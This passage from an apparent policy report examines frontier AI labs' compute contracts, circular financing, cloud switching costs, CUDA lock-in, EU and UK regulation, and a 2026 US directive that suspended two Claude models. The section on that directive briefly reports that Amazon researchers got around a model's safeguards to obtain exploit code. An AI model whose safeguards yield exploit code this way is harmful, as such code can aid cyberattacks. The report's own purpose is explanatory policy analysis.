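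董 cites a report in The Information that xAI trained a coding model on Claude's answers, and that some xAI engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts after Anthropic cut the company off in January 2026. Four months later, Anthropic was renting computing capacity from xAI. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that cloud suppliers could put their own AI products first when capacity is short, and could learn about its business from its orders.

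On paper, the SpaceX contract is easy to leave. Under the June terms, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, and either side could give 90 days' notice after three months. By October the price was set to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything, and neither side could give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other. Before the larger agreements, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. At the full rate SpaceX would receive about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to spend about $46 billion on all its firm longer-term contracts in the year to September 2027, so SpaceX could cut off close to half of Anthropic's planned supply with 90 days' notice.

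Other newcomers are also growing quickly, but John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many would find it very hard to make a profit in the next few years and that he expected mergers.

### A payment that comes back to the payer

Critics say much of the labs' demand is circular, as it can be when Nvidia invests in a GPU cloud that buys its chips. The November 2025 deals show how this works with a lab.

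Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, which Microsoft has to buy or rent GPUs to supply. In IREN's contract with Microsoft, the GPUs and related equipment cost about 60% of what Microsoft agreed to pay. At the same proportion, about $18 billion of Anthropic's $30 billion would go on equipment, much of it from Nvidia, so Nvidia's investment would have helped to produce up to $18 billion of orders. Microsoft would show a $30 billion contract in its backlog, and both investors could record a gain if Anthropic's value rose. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

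These deals are not improper in themselves, since Anthropic gets real computing and Nvidia ships real chips, but they are risky because several companies' finances depend on the same customer. If Anthropic could not pay, Microsoft would lose rent, Nvidia would probably lose future orders, and both would have to write down their stakes in Anthropic in the same quarter.

The main reply to concerns about circular financing is that outside customers now pay most of the bills. Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic $15 billion, a third of the $44.9 billion that Anthropic must now spend on Azure. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft is about $6.7 billion a year, or roughly five weeks of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic also raised a record $81.3 billion from share buyers in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record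 IPO* (2026).

This reply works better for some labs than for others, and Anthropic's position is not secure either. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has committed to computing for years, while most of its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic spent about 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure, and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third.

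OpenAI has a larger gap to close between its revenue and its commitments. In October 2025 Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, said the company was "in no position to make any of these commitments", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*. Its annualised revenue has since risen from about $25 billion in February 2026 to about $50 billion in late November, a figure from The Wall Street Journal. In Tunguz's rough schedule, its payments for hardware and cloud services reach $112 billion in 2028 and $295 billion in 2030, nearly six times its present revenue. The companies have since changed several of these contracts, and OpenAI could delay some purchases, but it would still need either very fast growth or much more money from investors, some of whom are its suppliers. OpenAI has also considered asking Nvidia to guarantee as much as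 $250 billion of debt for a planned site in Ohio, which would put Nvidia at risk as a lender as well as a seller.

American and British competition authorities examined the earlier partnerships. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. They found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They also thought the deals could make it harder for labs to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found no grounds under merger law to investigate Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. It reached the same decision on Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but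 did not control it.

Those decisions came before almost every contract in the table. Merger law is also a poor tool for this problem, because its test is whether one company controls another. A cloud can gain from a lab's spending promises without controlling the lab, and a regulator worried about financial risk would care more about who loses money if the lab fails.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported in January 2026 that AI companies were funding less of their investment from cash and more from borrowing, with private lenders playing a growing part. This matters for circular deals because a loan against a lab's contract brings in a lender who was not part of the original deal. The planned $36 billion TPU lease would bring in outside lenders on a large scale.

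### What is left for other clouds and buyers

Hyperscalers have so far passed some of the labs' work on to other clouds. According to Peers in *AWS Joins OpenAI Club*, Microsoft signed deals with Lambda and IREN, and AWS signed one with Cipher Mining, all on one Monday in November 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, nine independent GPU clouds were among the 40 largest cloud providers, according to Synergy Research Group. If labs use their own sites instead, the hyperscalers will have less work to pass on.

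Other buyers have a harder time because the labs can outbid them. Anthropic made its larger purchases after demand grew faster than the capacity it had under long contracts. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, had noted in May that Anthropic had fewer committed machines than OpenAI. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, nearly the same amount SpaceX received from its largest customer.

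At the June price, Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.27 per GPU-hour, and Google's contract works out at about $11.46. Microsoft pays IREN about $2.91 under its older contract. The comparison is rough because the machines differ and SpaceX's price includes processors and memory. But the labs were paying about what AWS charges ordinary customers for reserved capacity, on a scale that would normally earn a large discount.

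Even frontier labs wait a long time for capacity. Anthropic signed with Microsoft in November 2025, and its minimum spending began a year later. NDTV's *OpenAI To Meta* reports that OpenAI could use AWS immediately after its own November 2025 deal, but would not have all the capacity until the end of 2026. Anthropic's additional TPUs will not begin to arrive until 2028. Existing data centres are available sooner. SpaceX expected to hand over Colossus 1 within a month of the announcement, and Google's contract allowed about four months for the full 110,000 GPUs.

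This affects buyers differently depending on their size. The translation agency needs one server, which it can probably still rent on demand. An office that calls a model through a service doesn't need its own GPU, though its provider may slow the service or raise prices. A university group or ministry that wants a thousand of the newest GPUs next spring has the hardest time. Its order is too small to interest a supplier that is also negotiating with a lab, and too large to fill from spare machines. It can ask for an older generation or sign a contract a year ahead.

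Such a buyer should watch the SpaceX contracts in 2027. Google and SpaceX can also end theirs with 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. The June agreements with the two tenants covered about 435,000 GPUs, nearly six times as many as IREN's contract with Microsoft, and the October agreements cover more. If either tenant left and SpaceX had to find smaller customers, rents would probably fall across the market. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that frontier computing was so scarce that it could easily rent out the machines again. SpaceX had a motive to say this, because it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic, but the long waiting lists support the claim for 2027. A government planning to buy capacity that year should not count on a lab leaving early and making machines cheap.

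## How hard it is to move from one provider to another

Anthropic can leave SpaceX with 90 days' notice, though PitchBook estimated that an emergency move would cost billions. Most customers have far less to move, but far fewer engineers to move it. Regulators have dealt mainly with the costs on the old provider's bill, but the larger costs usually come from the customer's own work and the contracts it has signed.

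### The costs in the order a buyer meets them

One obstacle to moving is the egress fee, which cloud providers charge for taking data out. Copying data in is free. *Cloud Egress, Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives a starting price of 9 cents a gigabyte in Virginia and 12 cents in Singapore. AWS, Google and Microsoft have offered free transfers to departing customers since 2024, but with conditions. Azure customers have to cancel all their subscriptions, according to FAST LTA (2026), a data storage vendor. A company that wants to move only its AI service and keep its email and databases on Azure would not qualify.

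Discounts for committed spending can also make moving more expensive. Suppose a company gets 8% off a yearly bill of $1.4 million because it has promised to spend at least that much. If it moves a $400,000 AI service elsewhere, it may lose the discount on the remaining $1 million, or $80,000 a year. If the commitment has years left, the company may also have to pay the shortfall.

Software licences can cost more on a cloud that competes with the software vendor's own. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft gives customers an incentive to run Windows Server on Azure, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’*. AI models mostly run on Linux, so this affects the programs around the model more than the model itself. But a hospital whose records system needs Windows may keep that system on Azure, which gives it a reason to keep the model there too.

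Managed services are harder to replace because a rival's version, if there is one, works differently. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) gives the example of an online shop where each new photograph starts a small program that makes a thumbnail and updates the catalogue. Copying the photographs to a new cloud would not be enough, because the new storage must also be set up to start the program, and the program needs permission to read the files. Amazon and Microsoft also use different formats for the messages that report a new file. Microsoft recommends an open format, but this only makes the messages easier to translate.

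Engineers also have to rewrite and test access permissions, because each hyperscaler has its own way of defining which person or program may read which file. A mistake can stop the service or expose private data. If the cloud provider holds the encryption keys, the customer may have to decrypt its data and encrypt it again with new keys. A bank or hospital then has to satisfy its auditors that the new arrangement is safe.

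Code tuned to one kind of accelerator makes moving harder only if the customer also changes chips, for example from Amazon's Trainium to Nvidia GPUs. Staff who have spent ten years learning one cloud's tools and faults will be slower on another for a while, and some may prefer to change jobs.

### One move in numbers

Suppose a medical-imaging company stores 200 terabytes of scans on AWS, runs a model that reads them on a server with eight H100s, and wants to move both to Nebius. At late-2026 prices of $5.97 per GPU-hour for reserved machines at AWS and $4.50 on demand at Nebius, the server's rent would fall from about $34,900 a month to $26,300.

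Copying the scans would take about 44 hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection if nothing else used it. The company would then run both servers for two months, because doctors cannot wait while engineers look for faults. The engineers' time and pay are assumptions, and both would be higher for a company with many managed services.

| Cost of the move | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer | 200,000 gigabytes at 9 cents | $18,000 |
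| Running both servers | Two months' rent at Nebius | $52,600 |
| Engineers | Two people for three months at $15,000 a month each | $90,000 |
| Total | | $160,600 |

The company would save about $8,600 a month, so the move would take almost 19 months to pay for itself. Free data transfer would shorten this by only two months. With eight B200s, the price difference is larger, and the move would pay for itself in about nine months.

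An unfinished commitment would change the result far more. If the company were committed to renting the AWS server for another six months and had no other use for it, the company would owe $209,000, more than all the other costs combined. It would do better to prepare the move during those six months and switch when the commitment ends.

The company could also leave the scans on AWS and rent only the GPUs from Nebius. That would avoid much of the migration, but if the model read a terabyte of scans a day, the transfer fees would come to about $2,700 a month, almost a third of the saving.

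### Why CUDA ties code to Nvidia

These figures exclude the cost of switching to another company's chips, since Nebius rents the same Nvidia GPUs. That cost depends mainly on CUDA.

A GPU is fast because it does the same small task thousands of times at once. To brighten a photograph with CUDA, a programmer writes a short function, called a kernel, that brightens one pixel, and the GPU runs it for all the pixels in parallel. Nvidia's compiler translates the kernel into an intermediate code, and the driver on each machine turns that into instructions for the machine's GPU, so CUDA programs from years ago can still run on new Nvidia GPUs. Other chipmakers' drivers do not accept the intermediate code, and Nvidia's licence forbids customers to decompile CUDA programs to translate them for a rival's chip.

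Most developers write few kernels themselves. They call Nvidia's libraries, which contain very fast versions of common operations such as matrix multiplication and communication between GPUs. Nvidia's engineers tune these libraries for each new generation of chip. A rival has to write its own versions and make them nearly as fast, and its customers will notice any operation that is missing or slow.

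New research also tends to reach Nvidia users first. FlashAttention, a 2022 method that speeds up language models by reading and writing memory less often, first appeared as CUDA code, and the AMD version came later. A research group that wants the latest methods therefore has a good reason to stay with Nvidia even if it has no existing CUDA code.

AMD's alternative to CUDA is HIP, a deliberately similar programming language that is part of ROCm. A free AMD tool converts CUDA source code largely by changing names, so that cudaMalloc, the command that reserves GPU memory, becomes hipMalloc. Code that relies on the design of the chip is harder to convert. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre GPUs generally use groups of 64. A kernel that assumes groups of 32 may run slowly or give wrong answers on AMD's chips, even after the names are changed.

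### How far the tie had loosened by late 2026

PyTorch has done the most to reduce dependence on CUDA, since it calls CUDA or ROCm for the developer. The AMD version accepts "cuda" as the device name so that old scripts run unchanged. PyTorch's compiler can also generate kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs through Triton, a language OpenAI released for writing GPU code in Python. Google's XLA similarly compiles JAX code for TPUs and GPUs. For a popular open-weight model on vLLM, someone has probably already done the port.

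Running a model on another chip is easier than running it cheaply. In SemiAnalysis' test, Google's TPU beat Nvidia's B200 on cost after tuning by Google's engineers that few customers could match. GLM 5 cost much more to run on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's, probably in large part because of the fast links in Nvidia's rack, so better translation of CUDA code would not close the gap.

AI can now do much of the translation. *LASSI* (Dearing et al., 2024) used language models to translate GPU programs between CUDA and OpenMP, a public standard for several makers' chips, and fed errors back to the model until the code ran. About 85% of the translations from CUDA gave the right output, and around 62% ran about as fast as existing OpenMP versions of the same programs or faster. Today's models are far better at programming than those of 2024.

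AI is also unusually well suited to porting code, because it can check the new version's results against the original program's and time whether it runs fast enough. A company with a few dozen custom kernels may therefore no longer need a specialist team for months. It still has to test the results, since two chips can round numbers differently and a small difference can grow over a long training run. Faults that appear only when thousands of GPUs work together are expensive to find, because the tests need that many GPUs.

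CUDA gives a company that serves a common model little reason to stay with Nvidia, but it gives a laboratory with unusual code or very large training runs a stronger one. Anthropic runs Claude on Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips and has ordered AMD's, which shows that even the hardest ports are possible for a customer with enough engineers. Ordinary buyers are more likely to stay with Nvidia because fewer clouds offer them other chips.

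### What the British inquiry found and did

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the country's cloud market from October 2023 to July 2025. It found that technical and commercial barriers made switching providers difficult, and that Microsoft and AWS together had as much as 70% of customers' spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. It also found that Microsoft's licensing made AWS and Google less able to compete.

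The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set binding rules on matters such as prices, licences and technical links. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to open investigations into this status for cloud services and accepted commitments from the two companies instead. Tech Policy Press notes that these commitments are not binding. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls the decision a surprise and asks whether the CMA is making enough use of its new powers.

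*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped fees for customers who move their data to another provider and had connected their data centres directly to rivals' networks, starting with Google's. They also offer AI tools that help with a move. The CMA now wants them to make it easier for customers to manage logins across clouds and build systems that can run on either. Those tasks are closer to the expensive parts of the imaging company's move than the transfer fee was. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027, and Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that a full investigation remains possible.

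In a separate case on licensing, the CMA proposed in October strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and its databases, and must decide by 13 February 2027. It would first examine how Microsoft licenses this software to rival clouds. Microsoft disagrees with the proposal and says its products are open. *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses* (Adshead, 2026) reports that 25 organisations supported a designation. The Open Cloud Coalition estimated the cost to the public sector at £60 million a year, but its members include Google, which competes with Microsoft, so the estimate needs an independent check.

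### The Digital Markets Act reaches the clouds

On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to be named. The usual tests include having at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Hyperscalers sell mostly to companies, so their individual users are hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission therefore used a slower procedure that lets it consider lock-in and market position directly.

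That inquiry began in November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) argued that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure kept much of the new demand within their own ecosystems. This supports the case for modular stacks, since a company that chooses a cloud for its AI models may end up using the same provider's databases and login system too.

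Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply, and the Commission can fine a company that doesn't up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Kirkwood identifies two useful duties. One stops a gatekeeper from restricting customers who want to switch between software services on its platform, which could help a database company that sells to AWS customers. The other requires a gatekeeper to give customers continuous, real-time access to data they want to take elsewhere. But the law's drafters wrote few of the other duties with clouds in mind. A third inquiry, still open, is examining whether the law suits the cloud market.

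According to GeekRadar, AWS plans to appeal the Commission's decision, arguing that it could raise costs and discourage investment, while Microsoft calls the European market highly competitive. The Commission did not designate Google Cloud, so a customer leaving Google has to rely on the Data Act.

### What the Data Act ends in January 2027

The Data Act, a separate EU law, covers cloud providers of every size. Since September 2025 they have had to let customers switch, and they can charge no more than their direct costs. From 12 January 2027 they can charge nothing for the switch, including the transfer of data, under old or new contracts.

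The law also sets a timetable. According to *Switching between data processing services*, a fact sheet from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider has at most two months to prepare after a customer gives notice, and normally 30 days to complete the move. If the 30-day deadline is technically impossible to meet, the provider has to explain why within 14 working days, and the move can take up to seven months. The old service has to stay available in the meantime, and the customer can retrieve its data for at least 30 days afterwards.

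Providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented GPU servers, have to help customers achieve comparable results on a similar service elsewhere. Providers of databases, AI services and other finished software have a weaker duty, mainly to offer open interfaces and let customers export their data. The law firm Taylor Wessing believes they do not have to make sure that the exported data works at the new provider. The online shop could therefore export all its photographs for free and still have to rebuild the program that makes thumbnails.

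*What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027* (Stevens, 2026) lists the charges that will remain. The customer pays normal fees until its contract ends, and a fixed-term contract can include a "proportionate" penalty for leaving early. Providers can also keep charging their costs indefinitely for data that moves between two clouds in regular use. The imaging company would face this charge if it left its scans on AWS, though in the EU it should pay less than the list price.

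National regulators are still working out how to apply these rules. The Dutch competition authority published a draft guide in October, which Rijo (2026) describes as provisional in *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says*. The EU is also amending its data laws through the Digital Omnibus package, which could ease some duties for smaller providers.

Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* that ending transfer fees is harmless but unproductive, and that lawmakers should address how hyperscalers bundle their products. The imaging company's figures support their view of the fees, which were 11% of its costs even at list price. The deadlines and the duty to cooperate may prove more valuable than ending the fees. Providers must also tell customers before they sign if a service is very complex or costly to leave, so buyers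 can choose a simpler one.

### Whether independent GPU clouds are easier to leave

Leaving an independent cloud that rents out Nvidia GPUs with Slurm or Kubernetes usually takes less engineering work than leaving a hyperscaler, because the customer has fewer provider-specific services to replace and several competitors sell nearly the same thing. But the customer often signs a longer and stricter contract.

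| Obstacle | Effect of the rules | At an independent GPU cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for moving data out | The EU bans them for a switch from January 2027, and AWS and Microsoft have dropped them in Britain | The EU ban applies here too |
| Committed spending | Little change, though EU penalties must be proportionate | Often a bigger obstacle, because of take-or-pay contracts and deposits |
| Microsoft licences | Britain may act after February 2027 | Rarely matters for AI work on Linux |
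| Managed services | The EU requires open interfaces, but no working replacement | Fewer to replace |
| Logins and security | The CMA has asked for improvements | Often the customer's own system, which it can keep |
| Code for one accelerator | None | No obstacle if the next provider also rents Nvidia GPUs |
| Staff skills | None | Smaller, except where staff rely on the provider's own tools |

Suppose the imaging company reserves eight B300s for three years at the median price of $5.02 per GPU per hour, or about $352,000 a year. If it left after the first year, it would still owe $704,000, more than four times the cost of its move from AWS. If it had paid half the GPUs' cost in advance, the provider would already have some of that money.

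It is unclear how much the Data Act would help. Taylor Wessing points out that the law has no detailed rules on prepayments or on discounts for two- or three-year commitments. Courts may have to decide what penalty is proportionate when a provider has borrowed to buy GPUs for one customer. The law also partly exempts services that a provider has designed for a single customer and does not sell widely, so a government that orders its own cluster may have fewer rights than a company that rents a standard server.

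Contracts will constrain customers most when prices fall. During the shortage of 2026, a provider could probably rent the machines to someone else, perhaps for more, so it had little reason to hold an unwilling customer. If a wave of new data centres brings rents down, the customer will want to leave for a cheaper provider just when its current one most needs the money. A customer can reduce this risk by signing for a shorter term or negotiating the right to sublet the machines, though it may have to accept a higher hourly price.

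## Whether a foreign government can cut off access

In June 2026, the American government restricted Anthropic's two most capable models. Their customers had no notice, whereas a customer changing providers can usually plan the move for months. The restriction lasted less than three weeks, but it is the clearest case so far of a government cutting off access to AI that people in allied countries were using.

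### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

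Amazon set off the dispute when its researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. By the end of June, it had tested eight other models, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that account rests on a single source.

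Access returned in stages. On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among them. Foreign customers had to wait for the government to lift the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later on the hyperscalers' clouds. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to help test them.

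### What the law allowed and what customers could do

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. This one cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American products from military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using those grounds against all foreign persons worldwide.

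Lawyers also disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets text back, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The US Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no underlying technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests its members thought the government lacked this power.

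The government's best reply is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not list dangerous answers.

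These doubts did not help customers in June, because Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most customers had no remedy under their contracts, since their supplier was following a legal order. Customers who used the models through a hyperscaler lost access at the same time. Buying Claude from a cloud company protects a customer from failures of Anthropic's own website, but not from an order addressed to Anthropic.

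One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging government agencies, so such a plaintiff generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Negotiations between Anthropic and the government ended the controls a week after the suit. A foreign hospital or ministry could not have taken part in those talks, and its government had no formal right to.

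Foreign buyers also don't know under what conditions access could be cut off again. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the US government finalised a framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

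### A cloud account

Governments usually cut off access to a cloud account through sanctions. When the US Treasury adds a person or company to its sanctions list, American firms generally have to stop serving them, even without a separate order for the account. Firms may cut off more than the law requires because the penalties for a mistake are large.

The best-known case concerns the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

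The two accounts agree that Khan lost the service and that the rest of the court kept it. Microsoft did not specify in its statement who disconnected him, or whether the court agreed to it to protect everyone else's accounts. The sanctions did take away an official's work email, but the case does not support the claim by some campaigners for European technology that Washington cut off an international organisation's services. The court later chose openDesk, an open-source office package from a German state-owned company, to replace Microsoft's. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States sanctioned that August, told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts.

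Sanctions imposed by governments other than the US can also lead a provider to cut off access. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then cut off Nayara's email and other services in India, where EU sanctions do not apply. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

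Microsoft promised European governments in April 2025 that it would fight in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland. These commitments are useful, particularly if Microsoft includes them in the contract. But an export-control letter can take effect before a court reviews it, so the customer still needs a way to keep working during the case. The locally run clouds in France and Germany give some protection because their staff can keep the machines running during that time.

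### Software updates and licence keys

Software on a customer's own machines can keep running after its maker has to stop supplying it. How long depends on the licence. Some programs contact the maker's server regularly and stop if it doesn't respond. Others use a key with an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and a few licences never expire. A ministry that buys a "disconnected" cloud should ask which kind of licence it is getting, since a system with no internet connection can still stop when its key expires.

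Losing security updates does little damage at first and more each month. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department sent letters to makers of chip-design software, including Synopsys and Cadence, that stopped sales to China. It withdrew the letters about five weeks later, after a trade agreement. Chinese engineers could generally keep using the software they had installed, but a company that needed new licences that June had to wait.

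Open-source software such as PyTorch is much harder to withdraw, and export rules largely exempt code that is freely available to the public. A government can still make companies block access to the websites that distribute it. In 2019 GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. An agency that depends on such code should keep its own copy and employ someone who can maintain it.

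Governments that rely on open-weight models need the same precaution. China could stop its companies from publishing new models, and the United States might limit the use of those already published. After reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a group speaking for 179 founders and companies asked the government to control dangerous uses instead of publication. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others defended open weights in a joint statement. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If Washington restricted Chinese models, allied governments might find it politically awkward to use even the copies they had stored.

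### New chips and chips already installed

The United States can stop chip sales as quickly as it can cut off access to a model. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling its H20 chip to China would require a licence, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders as a result. But machines already delivered keep working when sales stop. A country with enough computing power for its current needs would run short as those needs grew, while one still waiting for its first delivery would have none.

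Chips that a country owns and has installed are the hardest to cut off. Nvidia said in August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned it about the H20, that its GPUs have no remote off switches. American lawmakers have proposed requiring chips to report their location, which would help officials find smuggled chips but would not itself turn them off. A foreign government could still block repairs, spare parts and new drivers. If 5% of a cluster's GPUs failed each year and the owner could not replace them, about 770 of every 1,000 would still work after five years, so the cluster would probably become outdated before it stopped working.

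Keeping GPUs in the buyer's country protects against a foreign cutoff only when the buyer owns and runs them. CoreWeave can close a Swedish hospital's account from abroad even if the GPUs the hospital rents are in Sweden.

| What the buyer depends on | What a foreign state can stop | How quickly | What the buyer still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model reached over the internet | All use of the model | Hours | Older models, if the order spares them, and other suppliers |
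| Account with a foreign-owned cloud | Logins, machines and stored data | Hours to days | Backups kept elsewhere |
| Licensed software on its own machines | Support, updates and renewals | Updates at once, use when the key expires | The installed version until then |
| New chips | Sales and deliveries | At once, with shortages building over months | Existing machines |
| Chips it owns and runs | Spare parts, repairs and drivers | Years | Most of the computing power for several years |
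| Downloaded open-weight model | The download site and later versions | Hours for the site | The stored copy, if it has machines to run it |

The speeds in the table are for an order that takes effect immediately. Governments often give companies a few weeks to wind down their business with a sanctioned customer, and Commerce could have done so in June.

### Why the location of data does not settle who can demand it

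A foreign government may want to read a customer's data more than it wants to stop the service. Farrell and Newman, political scientists whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite, distinguish between a state's power to close a chokepoint in a network and its power to leave the network open and watch what passes through.

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, lets American investigators compel a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors obtained a warrant for them in 2013, Microsoft refused to comply, and an appeals court decided in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data held abroad. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court.

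Investigators still need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause of a crime, to read the content of communications. The law gives providers a specific right to object when disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has signed an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia have. For customers elsewhere, a provider can ask the court to weigh the conflict under older legal principles, but the result is less certain. Separately, Congress in 2008 let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without an individual warrant for each target.

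If a French ministry stores its files in Paris with an American hyperscaler, French law applies to the building and the staff. But an American court can order the parent company in the United States to hand over any files it can retrieve, and the company then has to break one country's law or the other's. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Amazon says that since it began reporting such cases in 2020, it has not given the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

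Running a cloud through a separate local company can make it harder for a foreign government to obtain the data. Amazon could argue that it no longer controls the data in its European Sovereign Cloud, but a court might not accept this because Amazon still owns the German companies that run it. S3NS and Bleu have a stronger case because French companies control them.

Foreign courts can sometimes reach European providers too. In 2024 Canadian police ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud to hand over customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia, because it also does business in Canada. An Ontario court upheld the order in 2025, although OVHcloud argued that French law forbade it to comply. Nebius has data centres in the United States and shares listed in New York, so it could receive a similar American order. Since August 2026, the EU's e-evidence rules have also let a prosecutor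 in one member state demand data from a provider serving the EU, wherever the data is stored.

Encryption with keys that only the customer holds protects archives better than the choice of where they are stored. It works less well for AI because an ordinary server has to decrypt a document before a model can process it. Confidential computing reduces this problem, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker. The translation agency's clients might accept this for contracts, but a defence ministry would probably insist on its own machines.

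### The conditions on American chips abroad

The American government can also attach conditions to the chips that foreign clouds buy. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell the most advanced chips to several dozen countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. In January 2025 the Biden administration replaced these rules with a worldwide system that gave 18 close allies easy access and limited how much computing power most other countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew that system in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect.

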